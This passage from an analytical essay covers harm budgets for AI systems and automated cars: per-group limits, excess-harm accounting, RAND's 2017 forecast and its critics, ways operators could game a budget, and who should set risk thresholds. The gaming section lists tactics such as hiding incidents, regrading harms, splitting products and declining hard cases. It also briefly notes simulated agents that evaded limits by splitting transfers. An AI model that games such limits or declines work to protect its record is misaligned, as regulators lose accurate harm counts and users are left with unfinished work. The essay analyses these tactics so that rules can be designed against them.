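| Humans for children, the system for adults | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The system stays within a budget of 5 on average, even though it triples the risk to children. Shutting it down would protect the children but harm seven more adults. Restricting it to adults is better than shutting it down or leaving it open to everyone.

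Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose that limits on severe harm should hold for each affected group, not only on average. Their method for choosing how to deploy language models weighs benefits against costs, but sets limits on severe harm that no benefit can override. They warn that an operator who maximises financial return will tend to use its best models and checks on the most valuable requests. They consider it acceptable for some customers to get faster service as a result, but not safer service.

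*Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) adds that a risk can be acceptable in total and still unjustifiable if it falls predictably on the people with the least power or the fewest alternatives.

Such limits are hard to enforce by counting injuries when the group is small. The children's share of the budget is half a harm per 10 million uses, of which children account for 1 million, so a single injury would exceed it. But even a system that met the limit exactly, at 0.5 harms per million uses by children, would have a 39% chance of causing at least one injury in those million uses. Direct testing before release would be more informative, as it is for small groups of road users.

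### Counting only the harm above the comparator

A budget can also count excess harm, which is the harm the system has caused minus the harm humans would have caused over the same number of uses. In the original example, the excess falls by 0.5 per million uses on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 5 is about 1 in 800, so the budget would almost never stop the safer system.

An excess budget lets a dangerous system run for longer. A system that causes 2 harms per million uses exhausts an ordinary budget of 5 harms after about 2.5 million uses. With an excess budget, the same system runs for 5 to 6 million uses and causes about 11 harms.

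A good record also delays the point at which later harms reach the threshold. After 10 million uses at half the human rate, the system has caused about 5 fewer harms than humans would have. If an update then raises its rate to twice the human rate, it will cause at least 20 more harms before the excess reaches 5. Resetting the excess to zero whenever it turns negative prevents most of this delay.

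Koopman and Widen object to such credit on legal grounds, arguing that saving a thousand lives doesn't excuse a homicide. This is a good reason to hold a company liable for negligent driving whatever its average record, but not to replace its cars with more dangerous drivers.

Partial restriction works well when it removes the most dangerous uses, as in the hospital example. But halving all use of a system that is safer than humans adds half as much harm as shutting it down. Review is the best default when the harm rate is uncertain and harms are infrequent, provided the regulator can order an immediate stop if a fault is still active.

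### RAND's forecast for automated cars

The 2017 study by Kalra and Groves at RAND, which came up earlier in connection with public trust, applied the same reasoning to a whole country. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two possible futures for the United States:

| | Early release | Delayed release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
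| Safety at first, compared with the average human driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars account for 80% of miles driven | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The delayed cars become nearly perfect only five years after the early ones, so most of the 520,000-life difference comes from the later start in sales.

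Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Early release saved more lives than delay in all of them over the long term, and in most of them over the short term. According to the full report, *The Enemy of Good*, delay led at best to a similar number of deaths.

These are conditional forecasts. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the model doesn't predict how quickly people will adopt automated cars or how quickly the cars will improve. The user supplies both rates, as well as assumptions about growth in travel, the safety of ordinary cars and whether older automated cars can receive upgrades. Running many scenarios shows how the result varies with these inputs, but not which inputs are realistic.

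RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless car. It said neither he nor his employers had influenced the report, which went through peer review.

The assumption about timing turned out to be wrong. Consumers couldn't buy a driverless car in 2020, and Waymo's total driverless mileage by mid-2026 was less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year.

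RAND also argued that releasing cars early would help them improve faster through road experience. Waymo's large reduction in injury crashes shows that a company can make cars far more than 10% safer without first selling mediocre ones to the public. But Waymo did this with a limited fleet on real roads, so its record doesn't support keeping cars off the road until they are nearly perfect.

Kalra herself thought the best policy was probably somewhere between the two, because a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. The 2023 crash in San Francisco led to the end of Cruise's robotaxi service, but Waymo continued to expand. We can't tell from one case how the public would react to a series of deaths.

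### What the critics reply

Koopman and Widen object that early release can transfer risk from future road users to present ones. This objection is strongest if the first cars are more dangerous than human drivers, because people who never agreed to the risk would then die for the sake of later improvements. RAND's early cars are 10% safer than human drivers, so the average person benefits immediately. Some groups could still face more risk, and the 10% figure could be wrong.

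Nobody could confirm from deaths alone that a car is 10% safer than average. At one death per 74 million miles, it would take about 44 billion miles to have an 80% chance of doing so. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. A rule that allows cars on the road once they are 10% safer would therefore have to rely on injury data, simulations and the company's safety case.

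Safer cars can also increase deaths if they lead people to travel more. Koopman suggests that cheap automated travel could do this, and prefers to measure deaths per person instead of deaths per mile. If cars are 10% safer per mile but people travel 20% further, deaths rise by 8%. RAND's model allows for extra travel, so the dispute is about how much extra travel to assume.

Other critics think the comparison leaves out better options. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, argue that claims about lives saved have drawn attention away from other ways to make roads safer. Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) likewise objects to relying on the promise of automated cars for road safety, and to investing more than $100 billion in it. These objections matter most for public spending and political attention. They are a weaker reason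 to ban a car that is already safer than its alternatives, because a city can allow the car and also build safer crossings.

### How operators could game a budget

An operator that loses its licence when the budget runs out has a reason to make harm look smaller. The table shows what four tactics would achieve in the original example, and what evidence there is that companies use them:

| Tactic | Effect on a budget of 5 | Evidence |
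|---|---|---|
| Hiding half of all incidents | The budget lasts 20 million uses, with 10 real harms | One related case, involving Cruise |
| Regrading two of the five harms as minor, at a tenth of the weight | The total drops to 3.2, which allows about 3.6 million more uses | Prediction |
| Splitting the system into four products with a budget each | The total allowance rises to 20 harms | Prediction, though simulated agents evaded limits by splitting transfers |
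| Taking more risks just before the budget renews | The operator uses up the allowance it would otherwise lose | Prediction |

Cruise allegedly withheld part of a crash video from California officials, which is evidence that a company may hide an incident from a regulator that can suspend it. But Cruise had no harm budget, so the case doesn't show whether budgets make this more common.

Companies can also argue about which crashes count. Koopman and Widen give an example, inspired by a real robotaxi crash, in which a company wants to exclude several injuries from its safety record because the other driver was mostly at fault.

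In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they agreed with the concerns that companies may downplay risks to stay within a limit (1.44) and that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law (1.20), which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. These ratings are opinions about what could happen and don't show that any misconduct has occurred.

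An operator could also protect its budget by refusing difficult cases. Abbas and colleagues point out that declining a request has little effect on the operator but leaves the user with the unfinished work. A dosing system could pass its hardest patients to pharmacists, which would improve its record without making those patients safer. A regulator would need to know what happened to the cases the system declined.

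In the original example, hiding harms to stay within the budget would reduce total harm, because it keeps the safer system running. But without an accurate count, the regulator can't tell that system from one that causes 1.5 harms per million uses. A milder response to reported harm, such as a review, weakens the motive to hide it.

Penalties can also encourage reporting. If investigators find one hidden incident in four, an operator must lose more than four times as much when caught hiding an incident as when reporting it for hiding to be the worse choice on average.

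### Who should decide

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers are weakening risk thresholds established for nuclear power and other dangerous technologies. Their main concern is military AI. They say that governments have not agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable, and that developers and some AI safety organisations have taken over the decision. In their account, these groups justify looser limits by citing an arms race with China and speculative existential risks. Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse these groups of diluting engineering terms such as "safety case", which makes systems appear to meet standards that they don't.

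They base their view of who should set thresholds on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should measure risks and society's decision-makers should judge which are acceptable. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, the same as HSE's limit for members of the public.

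Starr also distinguished two scales for valuing harm, one individual and one based on total harm. On the individual scale, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, although the total is the same. Khlaaf and Myers West say that democracies use both scales, whereas autocracies rely too heavily on the total. A budget that simply adds up days of disability implicitly uses the total scale.

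This history is a good argument against giving developers the final say. It's weaker evidence that developers have lowered an existing limit, because Khlaaf and Myers West themselves say nobody has agreed on one for AI. They have a stronger case where a developer puts a general-purpose model into a weapon or a power station, because weapons and power stations already have safety standards.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a threshold, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their argument supports separate limits on failures that no competent person would cause. But the comparison with human performance is still relevant when a regulator is deciding whether to switch off a working system, because people will face the risks of whatever replaces it if the system is switched off.

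The case for letting developers set their own thresholds is that they know their systems best and can revise a limit as soon as a new capability appears, whereas a law may take years. Schuett and colleagues note that AI companies employ many safety researchers and have more resources than other research institutions, although they say this about developing safeguards, not setting limits. Medical device makers already set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

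Developers' expertise qualifies them to estimate how much harm a system will cause, but not to decide how much other people should bear. They also profit from a loose limit. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence thresholds scored 1.54 in the survey, the second-highest agreement of all 98. The table shows how the experts rated five options for who should set thresholds:

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
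|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts gave their lowest rating in the survey to the statement that companies alone should set thresholds. They supported input from companies (1.12) slightly more than input from the people most affected (1.04), and both more than input from the general public (0.66). They also wanted accredited third parties to check whether a system has exceeded a threshold (1.28).

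The late 2024 survey covered advanced general-purpose AI, so its results may not apply to cars or medical devices. Fewer than half of the 379 people invited took part, and many belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Support for panels does not settle who chooses the members or what happens if they disagree.

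Troxell and colleagues give a reason to include affected people that doesn't depend on their technical knowledge. Before anyone can calculate a risk, someone has to decide which harms to count and whose, and the people exposed may notice harms that the analysts left out. Troxell and colleagues would still give experts a privileged role in technical questions, and they don't propose deciding every limit by popular vote.

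Abbas and colleagues think operators should not set harm limits alone, and should publish the limits and the reasons for them. A sensible arrangement would have the developer estimate the harm, an independent body check the estimate, and a public authority set the limit after hearing from the people exposed. The US Food and Drug Administration already does something similar when it approves limits that manufacturers propose for updates to medical AI.

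The public authority should also choose the comparator, because a developer could otherwise pick one that makes its system look safer, such as people driving old cars.
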